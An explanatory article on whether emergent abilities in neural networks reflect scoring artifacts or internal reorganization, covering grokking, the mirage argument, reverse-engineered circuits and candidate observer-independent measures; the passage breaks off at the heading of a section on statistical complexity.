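# Observer-independent measures of emergence in neural network training

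## What is meant by emergence, and where the observer comes in

In research on neural networks, emergence usually means that an ability appears abruptly as a network gets larger or trains for longer. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Most task scores improve gradually during training, but a few stay near zero for a long time and then make a *jump*, or abrupt rise.

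A jump in a network's score can have two sources. In a *scoring artifact*, the network changes only gradually, and the rule that turns its outputs into a score produces the jump. In an *internal reorganization*, the network starts to compute its answers differently, so that a new and simpler description of its workings becomes accurate. Researchers have proposed mathematical quantities, called observer-independent measures of emergence, to distinguish between the two without relying on anyone's surprise.

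The best-known jump is in three-digit addition. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model (a network trained to predict the next word of a text), came in eight sizes. The paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), tested each size on 2,000 random sums and counted only exact answers as correct. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the results as 1% at six billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares the curve to a hockey stick. However, OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the steep part of the curve is a straight line drawn between two data points.

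These figures are now out of date. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) reports 98.5% to 100% accuracy on three-digit addition in models of seven to nine billion parameters, though only on sums that need no carrying. The earlier threshold was specific to GPT-3 and the way OpenAI trained it, so there is no fixed model size at which addition appears.

### A definition that depends on a forecast

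Most papers use the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Taken alone, that would cover plenty of gradual improvement, and CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that the sentence mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability. Wei and colleagues add both in the surrounding text. They write that emergent abilities "would not have been directly predicted by extrapolating a scaling law" (a fitted curve that relates performance to a model's size, data or computing budget). On a plot, the score stays near random up to some threshold and then climbs well above random. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this definition but notes that other researchers contest the suddenness.

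But extrapolation depends on the data points, the family of curves and the score that a person chooses. Changing any of these can make an ability gain or lose its emergent status without any change to the networks. Researchers already disagree about three-digit addition. Wei and colleagues list it as emerging at 13 billion parameters, where GPT-3 scored 8%. Krakauer and colleagues call the same 8% a slight improvement and put the sudden rise at 175 billion.

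Wei and colleagues also call the jump a phase transition. In physics, this means an abrupt change in the collective state of a system when some control quantity passes a critical value. Water freezes at 0 °C, and iron loses its magnetization above about 770 °C. Such a change counts as a phase transition whether or not anyone expected it. Wei and colleagues' definition again depends on foresight, because they mean a dramatic change that examining smaller systems would not have revealed. Krakauer and colleagues see further differences: temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" combines a mass of human text with billions of interdependent parameters, and it is unclear whether language-model abilities have distinct phases at all.

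### The older sense: a coarse description that predicts well

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace the term "emergence" to the philosopher George Henry Lewes in 1877 and credit its wide recognition to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued that nobody can understand a large aggregate of particles by simply extrapolating from a few of them, and that each level of complexity has new properties, which need research of their own. Wei and colleagues cite Anderson, but their definition retains mostly the first claim. Complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, built on the second.

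In that tradition, according to Krakauer and colleagues, emergence requires at a minimum that a system reorganize so that a new, usually smaller description can predict its behaviour without the microscopic details. The change need not be abrupt. Their example is a fluid. Molecular dynamics tracks the position and momentum of every particle, while fluid dynamics predicts the fluid's behaviour well from a few bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass.

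Going from molecules to pressure is a *coarse-graining*, a rule that groups many micro states (detailed states of the smallest parts considered) into one macro state. A toy example shows why some coarse-grainings are better than others. A counter sits on a ring of six numbered squares, and every second it moves forward by either one square or three, with equal chance. Grouping the squares into odd and even gives a perfect law that the counter changes group every second, because either move switches it between odd and even. Grouping them into low (1, 2, 3) and high (4, 5, 6) gives a weaker law, and the best available one is that the counter changes group two times out of three.

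Information theory can measure this difference. The *entropy* of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the uncertainty about its value in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47, and the counter's exact square, with all six equally likely, has log₂ 6 = 2.58. *Mutual information*, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X, where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The mutual information between the counter's present group and its next group is 1 bit for odd and even, the maximum for two groups, and 0.08 bits for low and high. Both groupings split the six squares into two sets of three, so the gap between 1 and 0.08 comes from how the counter moves, not from an observer's preference.

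Knowing the exact square, however, removes 1.58 of the 2.58 bits of uncertainty about the next square, which is more than either grouping removes. But it doesn't improve a forecast of odd or even, because once you know that the counter is on an odd square, learning which one adds nothing. People in the field describe this by saying that the macro description *screens off* the micro details. Whether the macro description predicts better therefore depends on the standard used. Anyone who wants to measure emergence has to choose a standard first, and the formal measures disagree largely because they use different ones.

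Emergence in either Wei's or Anderson's sense can occur without the other. Berti and colleagues conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. The fluid example shows why it isn't necessary. To show why it isn't sufficient, Krakauer and colleagues describe a computer program that works only once its final control loop is in place. Performance leaps when someone adds that loop, but no new level of description appears.

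### How an observer gets into the measurement

There are three routes: the scoring rule, prior expectation, and the choice of parts, states and timescale.

The observer's influence is easiest to see in the scoring rule. Under exact matching, a model that answers 775 when the sum is 776 scores zero, the same as one that answers with a word. CSET reports that the addition curve rises smoothly when each correct digit earns credit. Researchers disagree about how many other jumps disappear this way.

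The definition by Wei and colleagues brings in the observer through prior expectation. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) makes the basic objection that calling something unexpected presupposes someone who expected otherwise. Some theorists accept this and build on it. *A synthesis and a practical approach to complex systems* describes Peter Cariani's "emergence relative to a model", where emergence is the gap between what an observer's model predicts and what the system does. It also describes a proposal by Ronald and colleagues to make the observer's surprise a condition of emergence. These approaches are coherent, but they make emergence depend partly on the observer.

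Wei and colleagues discuss an example of this involving Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at 175 billion parameters, and in 2020 its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes they had suggested. This result would have astonished someone who believed the 2020 diagnosis but not someone who expected more scale to help, even though both were considering the same network.

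The third route is the hardest to close because it stays open even without scores or forecasts. Before anyone can compute an entropy for a network, they must decide what its parts are (single neurons or whole layers), what counts as a state (a neuron's activation is a real number, which someone may round to "on" or "off"), and how much time separates one state from the next. These decisions matter even for the counter on its ring. Its odd/even variable flips every second, but an observer who looks only every other second never sees it change. In *The Calculi of Emergence* (1994), the physicist James Crutchfield made the general point that what an observer takes to be ordered, random or complex depends on the data, memory and time available, and above all on the observer's class of models.

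Shalizi and Moore argue in *What Is a Macrostate?* that macrostates have both a subjective and an objective side. The quantities we can observe depend on us, but once those are fixed, the system determines whether states built from them predict their own future. The counter fits this account, since observers don't have to track whether it is odd or even, but any who do will find the flip. By contrast, the formal treatment of finite deterministic systems in *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) makes emergence relative to an observer, and that dependence disappears only in the limit, as emergent information grows without bound.

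A measure is *observer-independent* if its value does not depend on the scoring rule, the observer's expectations, or how the observer chose to describe the system. Candidates for meeting this demanding standard include statistical complexity (the memory needed by the smallest optimal predictor of a process), effective information (how much a system's present state, set at random, determines its next one) and synergy (information that several parts carry only jointly). Other candidates measure how much a network compresses, or how degenerate its solution is, meaning roughly how many ways the parameters can change without harming performance.

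### Grokking

To test such measures, researchers need a jump that they can reproduce with little compute and examine inside the network. *Grokking*, a network's delayed change from memorizing its training examples to generalizing beyond them, happens within a single training run. GPT-3's addition curve is less suitable because each point on it is a separate network.

Power, Burda and colleagues discovered grokking in small networks that learned tables of arithmetic modulo 97 (*Grokking*, 2022). In addition modulo 97, one adds two numbers between 0 and 96 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97, so 45 + 60 gives 8. Each of the 97 numbers is given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, and the paper describes filling in the missing entries of the table as much like solving a Sudoku. Addition was among the operations tested, but the main example was division. When a network trained on half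 the division table, its accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely changed before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces the effect for addition, again training on half the table.

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) report results for addition with a smaller training set, 1,882 of the 97² = 9,409 entries in the full table. Training accuracy reached 100% at step 1,000, but test accuracy passed 99% only at step 33,000. They describe the plateau in test accuracy between those steps, at about 19.9%, as near chance, but guessing among 97 answers would be right about 1% of the time. The network was therefore already getting about one in five unseen sums right during the plateau, so the later jump started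 well above chance.

Grokking also doesn't always happen. In five runs of a two-layer network that differed only in their random seed, Manir and Rupa recorded delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth run did not generalize within 400,000. None of the five runs of a plain four-layer network generalized. Power and colleagues found that when the training set includes more of the table, the training and test curves rise more or less together. This variation is useful for testing a measure meant to detect generalization, because the measure should give no signal in the runs that never generalize.

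Grokking is still defined by accuracy, which is a scoring rule, so the delay alone doesn't establish that the network reorganized internally. But anyone can save the network and measure its internals before, during and after the rise in accuracy.

### Three time axes

Measures such as effective information apply to dynamics, so they need a present state and a next state. In a language model, "next" can mean three different things, which Farid (2026) calls three clocks in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*.

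On the first clock, time is layer depth. Each layer adds an update to the network's activations x, the numbers its neurons currently hold, so x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ)), where ℓ counts layers and f has different weights at each layer. On the second, time is the training step. The state is the whole set of parameters θ, and in the simplest case θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L, a small step, scaled by η, in the direction that reduces the error L fastest. On the third, time is token generation. The model generates a token (a word or part of one), appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

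The clocks are nested. Generating one token takes a complete pass through the layers, and the parameters stay fixed during that pass. Training slowly changes the map that the other two clocks iterate. Farid also says where treating each of these as an ordinary dynamical system strains the analogy. A pass through the layers lasts between 6 and about 100 steps, too few for concepts that describe long-run behaviour to apply. In generation, the state is the entire text, which keeps growing, so the system never returns to an earlier state.

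The definition of a measure on dynamics must specify which time variable it uses, and studies of training normally involve two, the network's steps in processing an input and the steps of training. Researchers usually save copies of the network during training (checkpoints), freeze each one, run inputs through it, and compute the measure on its activations from layer to layer or from token to token. They then plot the single number from each checkpoint against the training step. The present and next states in the formula are therefore states of a frozen network, and training time appears only on the horizontal axis of the plot.

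For a small arithmetic network this leaves little dynamics to work with. Power and colleagues' transformer has two layers and produces a single answer token, so the layer clock ticks twice and the generation clock once. A single run is too short to provide statistics, so researchers have to gather them across many inputs. The spacing of checkpoints also matters. The step numbers that Manir and Rupa list for individual seeds are all multiples of 2,000, which suggests that they checked accuracy at that interval. A change that took 1,500 steps could look instantaneous in such a record.

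## When the score jumps and when the network changes

A scoring rule can produce a jump by itself. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of an exact match is then p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.98, exact-match accuracy rises from about 0.001 to 0.11, 0.35 and 0.82, while the expected number of wrong tokens, 10(1 − p), falls from 5 to 2, 1 and 0.2. The slope of p¹⁰ is 10p⁹, so raising p by one percentage point adds only about 0.02 points of exact-match accuracy near p = 0.5, but more than 8 near p = 0.98.

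*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this effect to give an alternative explanation of emergent abilities. It starts from scaling laws, under which the error per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N. If error is measured as cross-entropy, then −ln p = (N/c)^(−a), where p is the probability of getting one token right and a and c are positive constants. It follows that p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^(−a)) and that the probability of getting L tokens right is exp(−L(N/c)^(−a)), both of which are continuous in N.

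Moving L inside the bracket turns the formula for exactly matching L tokens into p(N/L^(1/a)), which is the one-token formula for a model L^(1/a) times smaller. With model size on a logarithmic axis, the ten-token curve therefore has the same shape as the one-token curve but is shifted to the right. If a is 0.5, a model needs 100 times as many parameters to get ten tokens right as reliably as one. The shift can push the rise into a range where researchers have few models, like the gap above 13 billion parameters in GPT-3's addition curve. Schaeffer and colleagues list this sparse sampling of large models as one cause of apparent jumps. Small test sets are another, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.001 gets all of 100 questions wrong about nine times in ten, and its plotted score is then zero.

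Multiple-choice grading causes a different distortion because it awards one point if the correct option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. If the correct option rises from 0.30 to 0.32 while its best rival stays at 0.31, the grade goes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score that grows steadily with the logarithm of model size becomes a step once someone reports only whether it exceeds a threshold. A benchmark averages over many questions, though, so its curve jumps only if many of them cross their thresholds at about the same model size.

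### The experiments of 2023

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI then offered four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact matching, accuracy jumped when the correct answer had four or five digits. The curves were smooth when the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to get the correct answer. With a larger test set, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact matching, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

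They next examined published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed a possible jump. Two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome.

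Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. In small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs, squared error fell smoothly as network size increased. When they instead counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a sequence correctly.

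The count of five metrics also depends on a cutoff. Each curve gets an "emergence score", which is the total gain across model sizes divided by a typical gain between neighbouring sizes, and according to Berti and colleagues a curve had to score above 100 to qualify. They point out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

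The rescoring of GPT-3 is more secure because both rules scored the same outputs, so any difference between the curves must come from the rules. But it shows only that the choice of rule can create or remove a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues did not look inside any of these networks, and they write that their results do not rule out genuine emergent abilities in language models.

### Jumps that survive a gentler score

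A smooth curve is informative only if its metric tracks the ability in question. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is one token away from the correct answer but off by 7,000. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, make the same criticism using 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, but 22 is much closer to 21. Edit distance can therefore improve smoothly while a model learns to produce text that looks like an answer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise argues that the dispute concerns both a metric's mathematical form and what it means for mastery of the task.

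A further problem is that researchers may identify the linear metric only after they have seen a jump on the natural one, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes. Some tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, have no straightforward alternative metric.

Some jumps also persist under partial credit. Wei and colleagues had already found four, in modular arithmetic, questions about chemical elements, French–English translation and phonetic transcription. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for more by changing the horizontal axis to pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the training text. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the checkpoints on twelve benchmarks.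 Checkpoints with the same loss performed about equally well whatever the model's size. Performance on eight benchmarks improved from the start. Performance on the other four, a multiple-choice exam and a set of school mathematics problems, each in English and Chinese, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but this doesn't necessarily support Schaeffer and colleagues, because a confidently wrong model can improve its score by becoming less confident. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 gets a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and a confidently wrong model gets a higher, worse score. Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores were no better than the 0.75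 of uniform guessing.

This is good evidence that a change of metric does not explain everything, but performance climbs gradually after leaving the chance level at a loss of 2.2, rather than jumping. The 2.2 figure also applies only to one corpus and one way of splitting text into tokens, and models with equal loss do not always have equal ability. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had matching next-token error but differed dramatically on downstream tasks.

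By contrast, Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. But the curves pool models with different designs and training data, which would smooth out any jumps if each model family jumped at a different size.

### Tasks that multiply

In the mirage argument, the product p¹⁰ appears because a person chose to score by exact matching, but some tasks already contain such a product. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small image generators on circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training set had four of the eight combinations: large red circles and the three variants that differ from them in one property. A small blue triangle differs from every training combination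 in at least two properties.

Okawa and colleagues used three classifiers to judge the shape, colour and size of each generated image. When they multiplied the three probabilities, the ability to draw small blue triangles appeared suddenly, late in training. With an additive score, progress looked smooth. The separate curves show that the networks could not reliably change the colour until the final stage, and the product stays low as long as any one factor does.

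In their toy model, a network picks up each of n basic skills with probability p at every step and never forgets one, so the chance that it has all of them after t steps is (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. For ten skills and p = 0.05, the chance of having any given skill is 64% after 20 steps, 87% after 40 and 95% after 60, while the chance of having all ten is 1%, 25% and 62%.

The formula is a product, like the one for exact matching, but a more lenient metric can't remove it, because an image with the wrong colour isn't a small blue triangle. The jump still doesn't show that anything special happened inside the network at that moment. In the toy model, the last skill develops in the same way as the first, and the composite ability can't appear until it does.

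*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) uses composition to separate whether an ability is predictable from whether it is emergent, two questions that the debate tends to conflate. If researchers know which skills make up an ability, and each skill improves predictably, they can forecast the ability even though its own curve looks abrupt. They don't have such a breakdown for most abilities of interest. More generally, a smooth progress measure shows that learning is predictable, provided that someone can identify the measure in advance. Anwar and colleagues argue that this predictability doesn't refute the claim that the ability is emergent.

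They add that a progress measure must be faithful, meaning that it tracks the ability itself and not some other quantity that happens to improve smoothly. It is unclear whether the measures in the literature meet this condition, and the evidence doesn't show that a suitable measure exists for every supposedly emergent ability. They also want a formal definition of emergence. Under current usage, an abrupt scaling curve is arguably necessary but not sufficient, and researchers have not agreed on what other evidence is needed. They think the physics definition of a phase transition may be too strict, because in-context learning (using examples in the prompt without further training) is plainly a new kind of ability whether or not it meets that definition.

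### Jumps between random seeds

Scaling curves usually show one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show that this can be misleading in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (first circulated as *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*). They trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. One task was to learn addition on numbers of up to 35 digits and then generalize to 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into a cluster that generalized well and one that failed.

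Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success grows from 30% to 45%, 60% and 75% over four model sizes. The average score rises evenly, from about 31% to 43%, 56% and 69%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90% between the second size and the third. Someone who trains one model per size could see a steady rise, a jump, or a curve that goes up and down again. Zhao and colleagues found that, for the same task, some seeds gave an almost straight scaling curve and others gave a jump.

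The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by a continuous quantity, the largest loss on any of its tokens, so they are not a product of exact matching. The team also found two clusters in language models. They randomly reinitialized the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, 80 times and continued the training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions in the mix, nearly all runs scored close to zero because the models couldn't answer in the right format. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored roughly at the level of random guessing or better.

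The distribution changed abruptly at one point, when networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and runs first succeeded at the addition task. One-layer networks didn't generalize at any width. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. It is well below the size at which most runs succeed, so the ability becomes learnable before the visible jump in a scaling curve.

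So a jump between two model sizes can be real for the individual networks without being a general rule about size. Researchers can also use a pair of networks with the same size and data, only one of which learned the task, as a control.

### Abrupt changes under a smooth loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for the opposite error, in which a smooth curve hides abrupt changes. If a network learns 100 things suddenly but at different times, and each contributes 1% of the total improvement, the overall loss appears to fall gradually.

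Their method, POLCA, tracks the loss on each example separately and divides each training step into movements along different directions in parameter space. In one step, movement along a direction b changes the loss on an example x by approximately ⟨b, ∇L(x)⟩⟨b, Δθ⟩. The first factor is how steeply the loss on x changes along b, and the second is how far the parameters moved along b. A further term corrects for curvature. The directions are those in which the loss surface curves most strongly at successive checkpoints. POLCA then clusters examples whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

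The test case was three-digit addition in a three-layer transformer with nine million parameters. Clustering by ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the sums that require carrying. Even in the best cluster, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry. With POLCA, 97% of the tokens in the best cluster did. In a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the clusters matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

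The carrying result suggests that the network acquires a distinct skill that the total loss doesn't reveal. It is weaker evidence that the network reorganizes, because Kangaslahti and colleagues identify directions in parameter space, not the computation that carries the digit. They also report that 35.5% of POLCA's clusters contain a hidden breakthrough, compared with none for ordinary loss curves. But they date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and even a very gentle curve has such a moment. The count therefore shows only that many clusters changed fastest after the overall loss had flattened. The evidence that they changed abruptly comes from the shapes of the plotted curves.

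### Runs that researchers have reverse-engineered

A measure of reorganization needs test cases with a known answer. A few training runs can serve as known positives because researchers have worked out what the network computes and when that computation appears.

The most complete case is a one-layer transformer that grokked addition modulo 113, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The network represents numbers as angles. In the modulo-97 version from the previous section, each step would be 360°/97, or about 3.71°, so 45 would become 167.0° and 60 would become 222.7°. Their sum is 389.7°, which is the same direction as 29.7°, or 8 steps, the correct answer.

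A network has no built-in operation for adding angles, so it uses trigonometry. It represents each input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a frequency that sets how far one step turns. It then combines these values using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine. It gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right remainder. At the basic frequency of 3.71° per step, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so they are hard to tell apart. The network therefore adds up the scores from a few frequencies. At 40 times the basic frequency, for example, the neighbours score −0.85.

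Nanda and colleagues call this mechanism a Fourier circuit, after the method of breaking a signal into frequencies. Performance collapsed when they removed the circuit's frequencies from the network's outputs, but not when they removed all the others. This is close to the screening off that complexity scientists ask for, because a few frequencies account for what thousands of weights do.

The new circuit developed gradually and was largely in place before the test score jumped. The network first memorized its training examples, for about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set). The circuit then grew until about epoch 9,400, while performance on unseen sums remained poor. Test performance jumped only in the last stretch, to about epoch 14,000, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorized solution.

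Induction heads are a less complete but more realistic case. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in a text to another. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied heads that continue repeated patterns: if "Lovelace" followed "Ada" earlier in the text, they raise the probability of "Lovelace" when "Ada" appears again. This takes two heads in successive layers. One marks each position with the token before it, and the other finds a position marked with the current token and copies the token there. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed within a short window early in training. During that window, the training loss had a visible bump and the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed no such change. In small models,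 removing the heads gave direct evidence that they contribute to this improvement, but in large models the evidence is mostly that the heads and the improvement appeared at the same time.

Masked language models learn to fill in missing words. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found that some attention heads in these models come to specialize in grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. This pattern, which they call syntactic attention structure, appears abruptly together with a steep fall in the loss, and scores on grammar tests improve later. When they suppressed the structure during training, the models did not develop normal grammatical ability, so the structure is not just a by-product of learning.

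### The percolation model

These cases show what changed but don't predict when. Lubana and colleagues try to predict the timing, starting from a three-part definition. They call an ability emergent if performance on a task that needs it improves nonlinearly, if several tasks improve this way at once, and if the model simultaneously learns a structure in the data that the ability depends on.

Researchers trained a small GPT-style transformer on an artificial language with a known grammar and known rules about which words go together, such as that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Every batch of text was new, so the model could not memorize first and generalize later, as in grokking. It learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs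 and objects fit together, and shortly afterwards it improved at unscrambling sentences. Much later, it began to match entities with descriptive properties it had never seen them paired with.

The theory concerns this last change. It represents each entity and each property as a dot, with a line between every pair that has occurred together in the data. If "man" has occurred with "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" only with "walk", a path leads from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic". A model could use that path to infer that lawyers can be stoic. No path leads from "lawyer" to "ring" if "ring" has occurred only with "telephone" and "telephone" only with "ring".

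Percolation theory describes how such a graph joins up as lines are added at random. With E entities and K properties, most dots lie in small separate clusters until there are about √(EK) lines. Beyond that point, a single cluster grows to include much of the graph. One class in the experiment has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which gives 162,000 possible pairs, but the threshold is only about 400 lines. The large cluster appears at a definite point in training, even though the number of lines grows steadily.

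Under the model, quadrupling the number of properties should double the training time before the change. Lubana and colleagues varied the number and found that the change in descriptive matching shifted with its square root, as predicted, but the change in unscrambling descriptive sentences shifted with its 3/2 power. They have no explanation for this second result, and when they doubled the number of entities, the exponent moved close to 2.

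A successful prediction of this kind is better evidence than a curve that looks abrupt. But the graph describes the data, and the main tests of whether the model had learned the data's structure measured only the model's output. Lubana and colleagues could design those tests because they had written the language. Nobody has a comparable list of the structures in ordinary text. The theory also describes a continuous transition, in which the large cluster grows from nothing once the threshold has passed. The curve therefore bends without jumping, as in the result of Du and colleagues.

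### The demand for evidence from inside

Krakauer and colleagues think that the dispute over curves is largely beside the point. In their view, the term emergence typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

1. Scaling: adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organization that has a simpler description.
2. Criticality: a rapid or discontinuous change, such as a phase transition, leads to a new organization with a new description.
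3. Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. Novel bases: the system discovers an internal "alphabet" of elements that encodes regularities.
5. Generalization: abilities that arise from one task help to solve different tasks.

Only the second condition concerns speed. The Fourier circuit clearly meets the fourth, since its few frequencies serve as an alphabet for all 113 numbers, and it plausibly meets the third. It doesn't meet the first, because the network's size stays the same throughout. It also doesn't meet the fifth, which requires generalizing to different tasks, because it only generalizes to unseen sums.

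Krakauer and colleagues set a higher standard of proof for trained systems than for physical ones. Water molecules are all alike, so any large-scale order has to come from their interactions. Training adjusts each parameter of a network individually, using a huge body of human text, so it might have programmed the behaviour in. They therefore hold that external behaviour alone can't establish emergence in a language model. Researchers must also identify the coarse variables inside the network and show that they screen off its weights and activations.

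Krakauer and colleagues apply this standard strictly. OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, appears to hold a representation of the board, which would be a good example of compression. But another study describes that representation as a large bag of separate heuristics, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose legal moves. They are more persuaded by Guth and Ménard's finding that the statistical pattern of an image network's weights changed in kind at the network size where test error peaked.

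Several continuous measurements of output don't meet the standard either. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in word length, vocabulary and other statistics, and infers a genuine reorganization. Agreement between several measurements makes an artifact of any single metric unlikely, but it doesn't show what changed in the network.

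### Four cases

Whether a score jumps and whether a network reorganizes are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| Score | Inside the network | Example | Evidence about the inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | Reorganizes | Grokking of modular addition, studied by Nanda and colleagues | Strong: they identified the circuit and tested it by removing parts |
| Jumps | No matching change | Image networks that Schaeffer and colleagues scored with an error cutoff | Indirect: the squared error falls smoothly, but they did not examine the internals |
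| Smooth | Reorganizes | Carrying in three-digit addition, studied by Kangaslahti and colleagues | Partial: sharp changes along certain directions, but no known circuit |
| Smooth | No matching change | One-layer language models, studied by Olsson and colleagues | Good for induction heads, which need two layers; other changes are possible |

Reverse engineering can prove that a network contains a particular new mechanism, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. The two rows without a matching change are therefore less certain than the first row. If a measure signals a change in one of those two rows, it might be wrong, or it might have detected a change that researchers missed.

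### What a measure must do

To sort these cases, a measure has to use the network's internals and ignore the score. This requirement is easy to meet but not enough, because rescoring a set of checkpoints doesn't change their weights or activations. Any quantity computed from the internals therefore passes the test that exact matching fails, including useless ones such as the average size of the weights.

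A good measure should also meet a harder requirement, which is to respond to reorganization and not to training in general. Memorization changes a network's internals a great deal, even in runs that never generalize, so the measure should distinguish the growth of the Fourier circuit from the memorization before it. It should also distinguish successful seeds from failed ones at the same network size, and two-layer models that form induction heads from one-layer models that can't.

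A measure of emergence should also get the timing right. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, a measure that tracks the generalizing circuit should start to move thousands of epochs before test accuracy does. One that moves only when test accuracy jumps may be detecting the removal of the memorized solution or just the improved outputs. Because the circuit grew gradually, a measure that detects only sudden changes could miss it.

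In the third row of the table, the score does not jump, so it cannot indicate where to look. Researchers would have to decide in advance how large a change must be to count, because almost any fluctuating quantity will bend somewhere during a long training run.

Nanda and colleagues' progress measures meet most of these requirements for their network. One of them, the loss computed using only the frequencies of the Fourier circuit, improves steadily during the long plateau in test performance. But the researchers had to reverse-engineer the finished network to learn which frequencies to keep. A general measure would have to detect the change without prior knowledge of the circuit.

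## Statistical complexity: the memory an optimal predictor needs

Statistical complexity is the number of bits about the past that the smallest optimal predictor of a process must store. It is a candidate for a general measure of emergence that requires no prior knowledge of a network's circuits. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced it in 1989, and it became the central quantity of computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store and transform information.

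### From pasts to causal states

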